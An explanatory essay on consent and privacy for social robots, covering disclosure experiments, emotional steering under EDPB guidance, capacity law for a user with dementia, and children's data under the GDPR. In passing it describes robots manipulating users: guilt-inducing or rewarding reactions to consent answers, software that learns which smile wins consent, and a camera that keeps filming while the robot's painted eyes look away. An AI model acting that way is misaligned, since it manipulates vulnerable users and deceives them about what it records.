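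Nobody in this experiment refused permission. In the videos with a permission question, the client answers "all", so the coach hears about the date night from all four robots. Viewers found the disclosure more acceptable because the robot had asked, although asking made no difference to what the coach learned. This should worry a regulator a little, since a consent question that everybody accepts without thought would also improve a maker's ratings.

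The viewers also had no data at stake and could disapprove without consequences, whereas Hanne has to refuse a robot that will still be in her kitchen the next day.

Their answers about timing are easier to apply. Of the 200, 99 wanted the robot to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it, and 100 wanted it to ask then and again at the moment of sharing. One person wanted it to ask only at the moment of sharing. This supports asking Hanne about alerts while her daughter is out, and checking again before sending one.

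### What people tell a real robot

In *Be more transparent and users will like you* (2018), Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues compared two real machines that registered people's faces for a recognition system. One was a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and the other was a kiosk with a screen that took people through an equivalent process. Each machine had one version that explained how the system would process and store the data and one that did not.

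The explanation improved people's experience of both machines but had no significant effect on how they thought about their privacy. But when both machines gave the explanation, the kiosk raised significantly more privacy concerns than the robot. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers found that the robot could also collect more private information than the kiosk, though the difference was significant only when both machines gave the explanation.

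The information was the same, so the difference must come from the machine that gave it. Perhaps the robot reassured people, or a kiosk's request to scan their faces reminded them of border control. An authority that checks only the text of a notice would miss the effect. The experiment was exploratory and covered a single encounter, so it can't show whether the effect grows or fades when someone lives with the robot.

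Warnings seem to change little either. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues invited 113 adults at a science festival in Barcelona to use ARI, the robot from the Paris day hospital. It recommended restaurants and offered to take a selfie, and people answered its questions on a touch screen. One group received a privacy warning before every sensitive question, such as one about allergies or a companion's disability.

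The warned group answered 59% of the sensitive questions and the other group 56%, which is no real difference. The warned group answered fewer of the harmless questions, 89% against 95%, even though no warning came before those. The researchers also report that both groups answered practically all the questions they saw, which does not fit these percentages, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the figures themselves. In an earlier study by the same team, only 6.2% of participants had intended to share personal information, but 98% did.

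A warning is meant to inform people, so the fact that they still answered does not prove that it failed. Some may have ignored it, and the researchers did see some people answer quickly without paying attention. But people may also have understood the warning and decided that finding a good restaurant was worth mentioning a nut allergy. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask them afterwards what they thought would happen to their answers.

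People may hold back when a robot's behaviour makes it obvious that it could repeat what they say. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), one version of a robot talked about its past conversations, which the researchers had invented, while it worked with people on a task. Participants told this version less about themselves than they told a more reserved one. One of them feared that it was "just gonna share what I say" with another worker. The researchers suggest this concern as one possible explanation of their result, and it is plausible.

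Other developers want the opposite effect. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tests whether people disclose more about themselves to a robot that runs on a language model and gives small signs of attention that fit the mood of what it hears. The robot's developers consider such disclosure crucial for robots in intimate roles such as elder care. They have a point, because a companion that hears nothing personal can't offer much comfort. But the same listening skill would also help the robot collect more data about Hanne.

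### The argument that knowledge is not enough

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that someone can know what a social robot is and still be unable to decide freely about it. They start from informed consent as used in medicine and research, which requires people to understand the information they receive.

Berzuk and colleagues argue that a robot that smiles or holds someone's gaze is designed to display a friendliness or attention that it does not have. People respond as they would to a living thing. Berzuk and colleagues think this response is partly biological, since even infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's. A physical body strengthens the response, and people comply more readily with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen. People still respond this way when they know that a motor produces the smile, just as they care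 about film characters they know do not exist.

The robot's looks also mislead people about what it can do. Someone who sees two eyes assumes the robot sees with them, but its cameras may be elsewhere. People also expect influence to run both ways, as it does between humans, but Hanne can't charm or embarrass her robot.

Berzuk and colleagues conclude that sociable design can damage consent by giving people a false picture of the robot and by putting pressure on their decision. Even if Hanne's robot tells her every morning that it is a machine, she may still let it keep its memory of her because refusing feels unkind.

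### A robot for an autistic child

The test case is a 2012 experiment in which Shamsuddin and colleagues had an autistic boy spend about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer of the behaviours associated with autism than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher.

Berzuk and colleagues argue that parents who believe their son needs the robot must accept the maker's contract as it stands or go without. The boy is the one the robot influences, and he may tell it secrets he would keep from adults, without grasping that it can record them. He may come to regard it as a friend, and Shamsuddin and colleagues themselves mentioned the risk of "permanent attachment". The robot's whole purpose is to change his behaviour, so nobody can simply tell the maker to avoid influencing him. Berzuk and colleagues write that informed consent may here be "merely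 a convenient legal fiction".

The case identifies the risks well, but nobody measured them. One short session with one child cannot show whether attachment forms, and counting the boy's behaviours does not show what he or his parents understood. Who can consent for a child is also a problem in therapy without a robot.

Berzuk and colleagues propose that designers of social robots aim to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and to preserve people's ability to decide for themselves whether to interact with it.

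They make the first goal concrete with a distinction from the philosopher John Danaher. A robot can pretend to have an ability it lacks, or it can hide one it has. Danaher considers hiding worse and calls it betrayal. He has in mind cases like a robot that turns its painted eyes away while a camera on the side of its head keeps filming. Something similar could easily happen in practice, because ARI has a camera on its back, and Aryania and colleagues cite research in which people worried less about privacy when a robot turned away from them. If Hanne's robot closes its eyes, its camera should stop filming.

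Berzuk and colleagues think Danaher is too relaxed about pretence, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much. That seems right for mood alerts. If Hanne believes the robot truly senses her sadness, she will not expect half the messages to be wrong.

Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed asked for features with the same goal, such as a light or sound whenever the robot records. A few wanted to cover or unplug its sensors. If Hanne covers the lens, she doesn't have to rely on what the robot tells her.

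### How far the argument holds

Berzuk and colleagues concede that many studies of persuasive robots are staged to exaggerate the effect, using robots that could not behave that way in the real world. Their example is an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a tedious task although they were free to stop, and nearly half obeyed. Yet they later rely on this experiment as evidence. Some participants said they obeyed because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. They were treating it as a machine, so their obedience is weak evidence of a social instinct.

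Another example is a robot that got people to reveal intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own, but it comes from a 2000 paper whose title refers to computers, not robots. *From Small Talk to Rapport* reports that people disclosed less to a talkative robot, although that robot passed on conversations with others instead of admitting weaknesses. Aryania and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that disclosed its vulnerabilities won people's trust. So the effect probably exists, but it depends on what the robot discloses.

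The field evidence is more modest. Passers-by stayed nearly 30% longer with a robot that asked for help when its script suited their cultural background, but giving a robot a little more time is very different from giving a company a year of mood labels. The kiosk experiment by Vitale and colleagues may better support Berzuk and colleagues' argument, though they do not cite it, because it involved personal data and held the explanation constant.

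They also point to Replika, whose users were so distressed when it stopped holding erotic conversations in 2023 that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The app was prominently marketed as AI, so the example supports the claim that knowing a system is artificial does not prevent attachment. It gives less support to the claim that a robot's body makes the difference, because Replika has no body.

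A bigger problem is that the argument may also invalidate consent that most people accept. A nurse also smiles when she doesn't feel like it, and a patient may agree to a blood test partly to please her. Few people would say that this makes his consent worthless. Berzuk and colleagues themselves mention an essay on care robots by Meacham and Studley, who point out that we do not insist that nurses feel the emotions they show. If consent were invalid whenever a social response influenced it, Hanne could not validly agree to anything her daughter suggested.

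*Knowledge Isn't Power* replies that people are vulnerable to each other, while a robot influences people without being influenced. This is true, but a practised salesman's influence is nearly as one-sided, and we still let people buy cars from salesmen. A more convincing difference is that a nurse has professional duties to her patient, whereas the maker of Hanne's robot may gain each time she consents. A nurse also doesn't try several smiles on the same patient, record the results and settle on the one that works. The rule that learned Hanne's taste in jokes would do this if its reward were her consent.

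Hanne can be fond of the robot and still give valid consent. But it is hard to call her consent freely given if the maker uses that fondness to get her to agree, or lets the software learn to do so.

### Whether better notices would help

Lawyers were debating notice and consent long before home robots. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove explained why he doubted that they protect people well. He argued that most people don't read privacy notices, and those who do can rarely judge the risk, because harm may arise only when the data is combined with other data years later. Too many companies also collect data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one. Berzuk and colleagues draw on Solove when they note that people's decisions about their data often don't match their stated wishes. Solove still did not want to abolish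 consent, because the law would then have to decide for people, which he saw as the other half of the dilemma.

Ryan Calo, another American law professor, had defended notices in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2011). In his view, the critics had mainly shown that long texts fail. A product can also inform people through the experience of using it, as when a phone's camera makes a shutter sound. Calo thought regulators should try such notices before giving up on notice altogether.

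The robot experiments partly support both Calo and Solove. The invented gossip in *From Small Talk to Rapport* seems to have worked as the kind of notice Calo describes. It made people more careful, whereas ARI's explicit warnings did not make them more careful with sensitive questions. A robot has a face, a body and a voice, so it can signal what it is doing in ways that a website cannot. Solove's objection is stronger for everything that happens after the recording. A robot can close its eyes to show Hanne that the camera is off, but it cannot use a gesture to explain who might buy the company or what her mood labels would reveal when combined with her pharmacy bills.

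Calo has also become more worried about design. In 2024, he and Daniella DiPaola argued that a product can create vulnerability, which is therefore not a fixed trait of certain people. On that view, an honest notice does not excuse designing a robot that makes people easier to persuade.

### Emotional steering

European regulators already object to some kinds of emotional pressure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) list emotional steering among the patterns that try to lead users into unintended and potentially harmful decisions about their data. The French data protection authority, CNIL, based its *Typology of Deceptive Patterns Practices* (2026) on these guidelines and defines emotional steering there as wording or visual elements that make users feel "good, safe or rewarded" or "scared, guilty or punished".

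The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch repeats an EDPB example in which a request for more data than necessary begins "Tell us about your amazing self!" By that standard, much of what companion robots say would be suspect. CNIL holds that every deceptive design pattern in its typology infringes at least one GDPR principle and that all of them run counter to fairness. According to Arthur Cox's *The EDPB sheds light on the use of dark patterns*, the EDPB was particularly concerned about motivational language aimed at children. Clifford Chance's *Deceptive design patterns and where to find them* (2023) notes that deceptive design may also affect elderly people more strongly.

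The guidelines address social media companies, so they do not bind the maker of a robot. But the fairness principle behind them applies to every controller, and an authority would probably reason the same way about a robot. It might also ask how the robot chose when to request consent. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Board publishes guidelines* reports on later EDPB guidance on the EU's Digital Services Act, where one factor is whether the use of personal data influences people's behaviour. A robot that used Hanne's mood labels to decide when to ask for her consent would be using her personal data in this way.

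A screen can steer people with colours and phrases, while a robot can also use its face, posture, voice and timing. Some examples of what Hanne's robot could do wrong, and what it should do instead:

| Steering | How it works on her | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| After a yes, it beams: "Now we'll be real friends!" | Rewards agreement | "Thank you. I've noted that" |
| After a no, it lowers its head and goes quiet | Makes her feel guilty | The same words, face and tone as after a yes |
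| "Without the mood guesses I can't look after you" | Frightens her, and is untrue | "I'll still remind you about your tablets" |
| It asks to remember more just after she has talked about her late husband | Exploits a low moment | It asks on an ordinary morning |

It is hard to decide how much warmth is too much. Decepticon's *Comments to EDPB guidelines on dark patterns for social media* (2022), from the University of Luxembourg, asked the EDPB to say which language is acceptable as well as which is not. The comments also argued that everyone is vulnerable to manipulation, so protection should extend beyond children and older people. A robot that turned cold whenever it mentioned data would not be neutral either, and might alarm someone with memory loss. A more workable rule is that the robot should respond the same way to a yes and a no, because a tester can check this on video.

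A maker could also measure the pressure to consent by borrowing the method of Vitale and colleagues. It would put the same consent question to some users through the robot and to others on a printed card, then compare how many refuse. If many more people agree when the robot asks, some of the difference may come from its charm, and some may come from speaking being easier than reading.

Offering people an alternative may matter as much as how the consent request is worded. In *Privacy First*, Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues deployed a robot in a public space, where people made real choices. Uptake rose when people could use a QR code instead of face recognition. Hanne's robot could likewise let her answer any question about her data on a card, which she can fill in when the robot is switched off.

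## Users who cannot consent alone

Two years after Hanne answered the robot's three questions, her memory is much worse. Her daughter now asks Example Robotics to switch on the messages about low moods that Hanne refused. A printed card would not help much, because Hanne may no longer understand the question. The GDPR does not specify who can consent for an adult in her position. That depends on national law, which varies by country.

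### One decision at a time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, contains one of the clearest tests of capacity. It does not bind a company in Hanne's country, but Ireland's newer law uses almost the same test. The Act presumes that adults can decide for themselves. A person lacks capacity only for a particular decision at a particular time, and only because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from someone's age, appearance or condition, and an unwise choice does not prove it. The words "mild memory loss" in Hanne's profile therefore do not establish whether she can consent.

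People cannot make a decision if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. Failing on one of these is enough. For the messages to Hanne's daughter, the test might work like this:

| Ability | What it requires | Hanne in the first year | Hanne two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Knowing that her daughter gets a message when the software guesses she is low | "So it tells on me" | Thinks her daughter is speaking through the robot |
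| Retain | Holding this in mind until she has decided | Forgets it by the next day, but passes | Loses the beginning of even a short explanation |
| Use or weigh | Setting possible help against worry and wrong messages | "No, she'd only worry" | Says yes to every question, including opposite ones |
| Communicate | Making her choice known by any means | Says no | Pushes the card away, and still passes |

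She may still be able to consent if she forgets the conversation overnight, because the Act accepts that people may retain information only briefly. She must understand the foreseeable consequences of saying yes or no, including that about half the messages would be wrong, but she does not need to know what a language model is. Her assessor must also explain things in a way that suits her. A photograph of her daughter next to a picture of a phone might work better than the robot's one-minute notice.

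Hanne could fail this test for the messages and pass it for a simpler decision on the same morning. To refuse a camera that watches her face, she needs to know little more than that it is there. Deciding whether the maker may train its models on her data is much harder, because the consequences are remote and she would never see them.

According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward, day-to-day decisions, while a health professional may have to assess it for harder ones. Consenting to a stream of mood reports falls somewhere in between. The robot should not assess capacity, because it would need to collect more health data to do so and its maker would benefit whenever it found Hanne able to consent.

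The GDPR also leaves open whether Hanne's consent remains valid after she loses capacity. The most sensible view is that it does for the same use, since people make such choices partly with the future in mind, but someone must be able to withdraw it for her. If Hanne herself objects, the robot should stop, whether or not she would pass a test of capacity.

### Who may decide in her place

Under the English rules, the daughter's position depends on a document she may not have.

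| Who | Source of authority | Can they consent to the messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney | Hanne chose them, in a lasting power of attorney, while she had capacity | Yes, if the power covers this kind of decision |
| Deputy, called a guardian in many countries | A court appointed them | Yes, if the court's order covers it |
| Care home or carer | The Act protects carers from liability for acts of care in her best interests | No, though they may use the robot in her care |
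| Daughter without formal authority | None | No, but those who decide should normally consult her |
| Nobody | None | No, so functions that need consent stay off |

Attorneys, deputies and carers must all act in Hanne's best interests. They must involve her as far as they reasonably can and consider her past and present wishes, including anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity. They must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. If Hanne is confused because of an infection, a decision about mood reports can wait until she recovers. A carer can't override a valid decision that an attorney or deputy has made within their authority.

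If a carer reasonably believes that Hanne cannot decide and that a session with the robot is in her best interests, the Act protects the carer from liability as if Hanne had agreed. This protection covers only the carer's liability, so a company that wants Hanne's mood labels must still satisfy the GDPR. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, also treats consent to care and the lawful basis for handling personal information as separate matters.

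Being next of kin does not by itself entitle someone to see a relative's data, though families often assume it does. The ICO's *Right of access*, guidance from the UK's data protection authority, describes a daughter who has accompanied her elderly mother to the same building society for years. The staff know her, but they still need her mother's written authority before they can show her the mother's data. Under the guidance, if the mother has lost capacity, an attorney with authority over her property and affairs can make the request. Example Robotics should be at least as careful before it starts sending Hanne's health data to her daughter.

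If nobody has the authority to consent for the user, the company could ask the family to go to court, though that requires a lot of effort relative to the robot's use in the kitchen. The company could also switch off the features that need consent.

### Deciding for someone or helping them decide

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General comment No. 1* (2014), rejects both the capacity test and the best-interests rule. The Committee monitors the UN disability convention, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It distinguishes substituted from supported decision-making. In substituted decision-making, the law takes a decision away from a person and gives it to someone else, who chooses what seems objectively best, sometimes against the person's will. In supported decision-making, the person keeps the decision and gets help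 with it, such as plain language, a communication aid or a trusted friend. If nobody can establish what the person wants even after significant efforts, the Committee requires the decision to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

The two approaches could lead to different decisions for Hanne. An attorney applying the best-interests rule would have to consider her refusal, but could still decide that a woman living alone with failing memory is safer if someone gets the messages. Under the Committee's approach, the decision depends on what Hanne would want, and she has already said no. But she refused because her daughter would worry, and she might answer differently now that her daughter worries all the time anyway.

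The Committee objects to capacity tests because authorities apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and because testing presupposes that the inner workings of the mind can be measured. The first objection is strong for personal data. Nobody tests a healthy 40-year-old before he accepts a privacy policy, yet if Solove is right about how badly people judge privacy risks, he might well fail the part of the test that assesses how he weighs information. The second objection applies nearly as much to the Committee's own solution, since interpreting Hanne's will also means guessing what she thinks.

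Dropping the test would also remove a protection. If Hanne says yes to everything, a rule that accepts every yes mainly benefits whoever is asking. The Committee wants safeguards against undue influence, and lists fear, aggression, threat, deception and manipulation as signs of it. But none of these signs may be present when a cheerful robot asks an honest question of someone who agrees with everything.

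The Committee's general comments do not bind governments, which have not followed them very far. The International Disability Alliance (2025) reproduces the Committee's recent criticism of Finland, where many disabled people are still under guardianship. Ireland has three levels of support. At the first, an assistant helps someone gather and understand information. At the second, a co-decision-maker shares the authority to decide with the person, as O'Keeffe (2025) explains in *Co-decision-making in the assisted decision-making (Capacity) Act 2015*. At the third, a court appoints a representative to decide. O'Keeffe, a geriatrician, supports co-decision-making but finds the capacity test for it complex. The third level would not satisfy the Committee, which says that keeping substituted decisions alongside supported ones falls short of the convention.

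When a robot asks for consent, support mostly means having another person in the room. The robot can use shorter sentences, but it should not help Hanne think about a request from its own maker. Planning ahead also helps, and both the Committee and the English Act give weight to it. While she still can, Hanne could say, "Don't send my daughter messages about my mood, even if I forget I said this." Whoever decides for her later should see that statement, along with the refusal already on file.

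### What counts as a yes

When someone else gives legally valid consent for a user, the user's own willingness is called assent. *Trust, consistency and transparency*, a study of respite care at home, required affirmative agreement, which could be non-verbal, and some ability to make a meaningful decision. The threshold for refusal is much lower. Under the Health Research Authority's *Compliance with national legislation regarding Adults unable to consent*, a set of British rules, researchers may not do anything that a participant who lacks capacity appears to object to, except to prevent harm or relieve pain. They must also withdraw anyone who indicates "in any way" a wish to leave, unless stopping treatment could seriously endanger the person's health.

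Studies of robots in dementia care have often been less strict about who signs the consent form. In *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tried LOVOT, a small Japanese robot on wheels, with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Some residents signed for themselves, but a "guardian" (a spouse, daughter or son) signed for most of them. This is odd because mild dementia was a condition for taking part, and many people with mild dementia can decide whether to spend half an hour with a robot. The paper describes no test of each resident's capacity to consent. The researchers held meetings beforehand where residents could ask questions, and they excluded anyone who refused.

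*Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, which analysed residents' facial expressions in video clips, used the stage of dementia to determine who could consent. Residents who scored 0 or 1 on a common dementia scale consented for themselves. Family members consented for those who scored 2 or 3, who then had the procedure explained to them in plain language. Stage is easy to apply, but it is a weak guide to whether a person can make a particular decision. *A single-blind, parallel-group randomised trial* of remote therapy for anxiety came closer to the four-part test, because its researchers planned to check whether each person understood the study and what taking part would involve.

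In *Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024), two researchers steered a plant-watering robot by remote control through the common rooms of a care home for people with dementia. They filmed 15 residents in 27 situations without asking them any questions. The residents' legal guardians had consented, and staff told the residents about the study, though nobody could be sure how much they understood. On the ethics committee's advice, the team counted a positive or neutral reaction as consent and a negative one as withdrawal.

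The researchers had a humane reason, as the home's management had warned that questions could distress people with severe dementia. But a neutral reaction is a weak sign of agreement. In two of the 27 situations nobody reacted, and somebody who doesn't notice a robot hasn't agreed to anything. A smile is also hard to interpret, since a resident can enjoy the robot without realising that there is a camera beside it. In three situations residents responded aggressively, and some residents tried to tip the robot over. They may have wanted it gone, or they may just have been curious and rough.

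In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026), ten Canadian residents with dementia spent two sessions a week for four weeks with Paro, a robotic seal. Families signed consent forms for residents who couldn't. The researchers asked for verbal assent at the start of each session and again as Paro moved from one person to the next, and they ended a person's turn at any sign of discomfort. They asked separately about filming, and some residents were happy to hold the seal but preferred that the researchers take notes instead. Paro's microphone picks up tone of voice, but the robot doesn't store the sound.

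People can show assent without signing anything, as Ames, To and colleagues (2026) showed in *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a 12-bed hospital ward in Australia. An assistant offered patients virtual reality, a soft doll with a heartbeat or a game projected onto a table, and judged their answers from their words, facial expressions and body language. The study recorded no names or record numbers, and posters informed families. Patients accepted 182 of 195 invitations.

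That 93% probably reflects repeated invitations to fewer than 30 people, since the full ward admitted only 14 new patients during the study. Most of them may have enjoyed the activities, but the person interpreting their facial expressions had been hired to promote the devices and also rated how well they worked. Someone without a stake in the result would be better placed to judge whether a hesitant patient had agreed.

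Signs of refusal are easier to act on, because a mistake does little harm. If a person with dementia covers the lens with a tea towel, turns the robot to the wall or unplugs it, the recording should stop. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* quotes a warning that people who forget why someone is monitoring them may become anxious and disable or destroy the equipment. A carer who finds the robot unplugged should therefore ask what the person disliked before plugging it back in.

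Simple signals, such as covering the lens or saying "go away", are a more reliable way to decide when to pause the robot than using emotion software to detect distress, and they need no mood profile. The software would have to analyse a person's face even if that analysis is what she objects to. It also mistakes many older people's resting expressions for sadness or anger.

The LOVOT study also suggests limiting the data a robot stores when valid consent is doubtful. The robot can photograph and recognise faces, but Dinesen and colleagues kept it offline because of the GDPR and to avoid storing data on the manufacturer's server in Japan. The residents could still hold it. The researchers collected plenty of other data, including each resident's life history and symptoms, by interviewing staff. If Hanne's family cannot find anyone entitled to sign for her, they could likewise keep a robot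 that holds no lasting record of her.

### What privacy means to people with dementia

Most of these arrangements are based on the idea that privacy means keeping others out. For *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care*, Buhr (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 relatives in Germany. Many of them thought about privacy in terms of relationships. Buhr described four devices to them, with pictures: a GPS tracker, a dressing aid that gives prompts, a robot that helps people dress, and a camera that reads emotions to spot challenging behaviour early. Most participants knew only the tracker.

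Mr. Krüger, who is 79 and has early dementia, compared the emotion camera with prison, where "you're under surveillance", whereas in a family people watch you to help you. For him, the purpose and the relationship made the difference. Ms. Schmidt, 84, said she would swear at a robot that got in the way of her walker, then turned to her daughter and said that her daughter would know if she ever did need one. Ms. Braun, 81, who lives in a care home, likes company but insists on deciding when to be alone.

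One relative, Ms. Werner, said her husband with advanced dementia still enjoys visitors, but almost only in his own house, because elsewhere he fears the two of them won't find their way back. Buhr worries that visitors may stay away from a house where they feel monitored. If the robot puts off Hanne's neighbour, it may do Hanne more harm than good.

Buhr concludes that close relationships can make privacy possible as well as threaten it. A wife who tracks her husband's location may allow him to keep living at home, where he still has privacy from other people. On this view, an emotion camera need not violate privacy if only close relatives can see the data. Buhr also recommends introducing such systems gradually and keeping their use reversible.

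The interviews help correct the idea that consent means one person reading a form alone. They are weaker evidence of what people would do, because nobody used the devices, and Buhr supports some of the main points by quoting only one person. Ms. Schmidt's daughter was also present when she spoke. Mr. Krüger's comparison involves his family and a prison, so it doesn't cover a robot maker that keeps the footage.

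### When the daughter decides and also receives the data

Hanne's daughter may now be the one who judges whether her mother can decide, makes the decision and receives the messages. She probably means well, but she also has a personal interest in the outcome, because the messages would reassure her or save her a journey, and the robot may have recorded things Hanne said about her.

A robot maker can't assume that a user's relatives have good intentions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's (2025) definition of an at-risk adult includes people with dementia and people who live with domestic violence or coercive control, and someone may be in both groups. A profile that records when a user feels low, who visits her and whether she worries about money would be very useful to a relative who wanted to control her.

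The ICO's guidance partly deals with this. If an organisation suspects that a person doesn't realise how much a relative will see, it can contact the person first and offer to send the data to them instead. If the person doesn't reply, the organisation should give the data to the authorised relative. This default may work for a busy customer with a solicitor, but someone with dementia will probably not reply, and the relative would then receive all of their data.

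It would be better to limit the relative's access from the start. Ireland's Decision Support Service gives the example of Mary, who helps her mother Breda under a formal agreement. Mary can see relevant records and explain the choices, but only as far as Breda agreed, and Breda still decides. A robot could follow the same principle. Hanne's daughter might receive fall alarms and reminders of clinic visits but have no access to Hanne's conversations with the robot, even if she later becomes Hanne's attorney for money matters.

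Where possible, someone other than the recipient, such as Hanne's sister or an independent advocate, should decide about the messages on mood. If there is only the daughter, she should at least have to record what Hanne said while Hanne could still decide, and why she is departing from it. Example Robotics could also start with a month's trial, tell Hanne each time it sends a message, and stop the messages if she becomes upset.

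### The care home's power

In a care home, the organisation that wants the robot often also judges whether residents object to it. Staff decide when to bring the robot, interpret the resident's face and write the notes, and they have their own reasons to want it. A care worker in Ohno's study hoped for something that "frees up a little bit of time" for staff. That wish is understandable in a short-staffed home, but it makes staff more likely to read a neutral face as consent.

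Refusing can also be impractical. Graf's ship moved through the common room, so a resident who disliked it would have had to leave or wait until someone removed it. Neither option suits someone like Ms. Braun, who wants to choose her company. A home could limit the robot to one room and certain hours, so that people who don't want to be around it or its microphone still have a lounge to use. The home also needs to record refusals where the next shift will find them.

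The home should also offer toys without sensors. Staff in Ohno's study said that residents liked stuffed animals "just as much" as Paro. These toys make it easier to refuse the robot, since the resident still has a source of comfort, and the home may find that it doesn't need emotional data at all.

### Emotional data of people with intellectual disabilities

Some people need help communicating their feelings, and sensors can seem an obvious way to provide it. In *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), Shukla, Oliver and Puig describe a robot that would lead memory and thinking exercises with adults with intellectual disabilities. Software would estimate the person's emotion and engagement from heart rate and skin conductance, measured by a wristband, and possibly from camera footage. The robot would continue, encourage the person or stop, in agreement with a carer.

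Care experts told the team that the users had difficulty recognising and expressing their emotions, so bodily signals seemed the most useful measure. The researchers first had to ask parents or legal guardians for consent. To limit storage, they planned to use recorded emotional data only offline, to train the software, after which the robot would capture and process signals live. This division is sensible because a robot needs to know how someone feels now, but rarely how they felt months ago. However, the training recordings would still be sensitive, and the paper describes a plan without reporting how well it worked.

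Shukla and colleagues also asked who should judge whether collecting this much data is proportionate. They named researchers, families, health-care providers and professional organisations, but not the users. Someone who struggles to describe a feeling may still be able to say whether the wristband is annoying. This is worth asking before every session, because difficulty in expressing emotion also makes a refusal easier to miss.

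In *Project DECIDE II*, German researchers studying decisions about future care planned to support consent by giving people with dementia plain-language information and lists of keywords. If someone else consents for a participant, the participant must still assent. The same tools would suit many people with intellectual disabilities.

### Children

Unlike Hanne, who is losing the power to decide, children gain it as they grow. Article 8 of the GDPR sets an age at which a child can consent to online services offered directly to children. The default is 16, and member states may lower it to as little as 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, Italy and Austria 14, and Sweden 13. Below that age, consent is valid only if someone with parental responsibility gives or authorises it. The company must make reasonable efforts to check this, given the available technology. A 2025 Italian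 law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI at all.

Suppose Emil, who is nine, has a talking rabbit robot that gets its answers from the maker's servers. The robot is almost certainly an online service, and its maker can't credibly claim that a toy rabbit is for adults only. If the maker relies on consent to store what Emil says, it needs a parent's consent. Emil's own consent has no legal effect here, but the rabbit should still switch off if he says no.

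Parental consent is not always required. Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when the maker relies on consent, so a maker could argue instead that it has a legitimate interest in processing a child's data, for example to keep the robot secure. The GDPR requires that interest to be balanced against the child's, which it gives particular weight. Recital 38 also says that children should not need a parent's consent for preventive or counselling services offered directly to them, which might cover a helpline's robot but probably not a toy that chats about feelings.

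Article 8 refers only to ordinary consent under Article 6 and does not set an age at which a teenager can give explicit consent for health data, such as a record of panic attacks. Unless national law gives a clear answer, a cautious maker would ask both the teenager and a parent. Article 8 generally does not apply to a clinic that uses a robot in face-to-face therapy, as in the experiment with the autistic boy and NAO. National rules on treating minors then determine who consents.

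It is harder to say whether Emil can keep what he tells the rabbit from his parents. He has the right to see his data even while he is too young to exercise it, and a parent can usually exercise it for him if he isn't competent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds that this must be in the child's best interests, and that guardians have no automatic entitlement to a child's data. An older child may be able to exercise the right alone. The ICO sets no fixed age for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but suggests 12, the age used in Scotland, as a guide. Organisations should consider the child's maturity, any duty of confidence, any allegations of abuse and whether the child has said that parents should not see the data.

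So a 14-year-old has a good chance of keeping a conversation from her parents, much better than a nine-year-old's, but neither can keep it from the company. A robot should never tell a child "I won't tell anyone" when its maker stores what the child says. Emil's rabbit could say, "The company that makes me keeps what you tell me, and your mum and dad can ask to see it."

Parents usually open an app instead of making a formal request. Reading it may fall under the household exemption, but the maker is responsible for what the app shows. The app could give Emil's parents the settings, the time he spends with the rabbit and a button to delete recordings, without displaying every conversation. The maker also has to decide in advance what happens if a child says that someone at home is hurting him, since an automatic message to the parents might go to that person.

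## What happens to the data after the user agrees

Emil's parents may decide never to read what he tells the rabbit, but the robot's maker still holds the conversations, and other companies may hold copies. Users can't see what happens to their data after they agree. The GDPR gives the maker duties at every stage of handling the data, whatever the user agreed to.

### Where one remark goes

Suppose that Hanne, in her first year with the robot, says, "My knees kept me awake again." The robot sends a recording to Example Robotics, whose servers turn it into text. The company keeps the recording for a day and the text for 30 days, as described in her booklet. Its software also adds "knee pain, sleeps badly" to her profile and keeps the entry there until she deletes it. That night a backup copies the text and the profile.

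To get a reply, the servers send Hanne's remark to the company that runs the language model, along with whatever in her profile looks relevant. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the servers send this background again each time she speaks. If she makes 20 remarks in an evening, the company may receive pieces of her profile 20 times.

The GDPR requires a contract under which the supplier uses the data only on the maker's instructions and deletes or returns them when the service ends. A supplier may still keep requests for some weeks to look for misuse, so the maker has to negotiate that period down or disclose it. A court order can also override a promise to delete. In 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times's copyright case made OpenAI preserve, for several months, chats it would otherwise have deleted.

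Data can also leave through a robot's phone app. Amir (2026), in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, reports that AI toy apps track users and collect personal data, and that smart toys may have more permissions than they should. Parents who worry about a toy's camera may not think to check its app.

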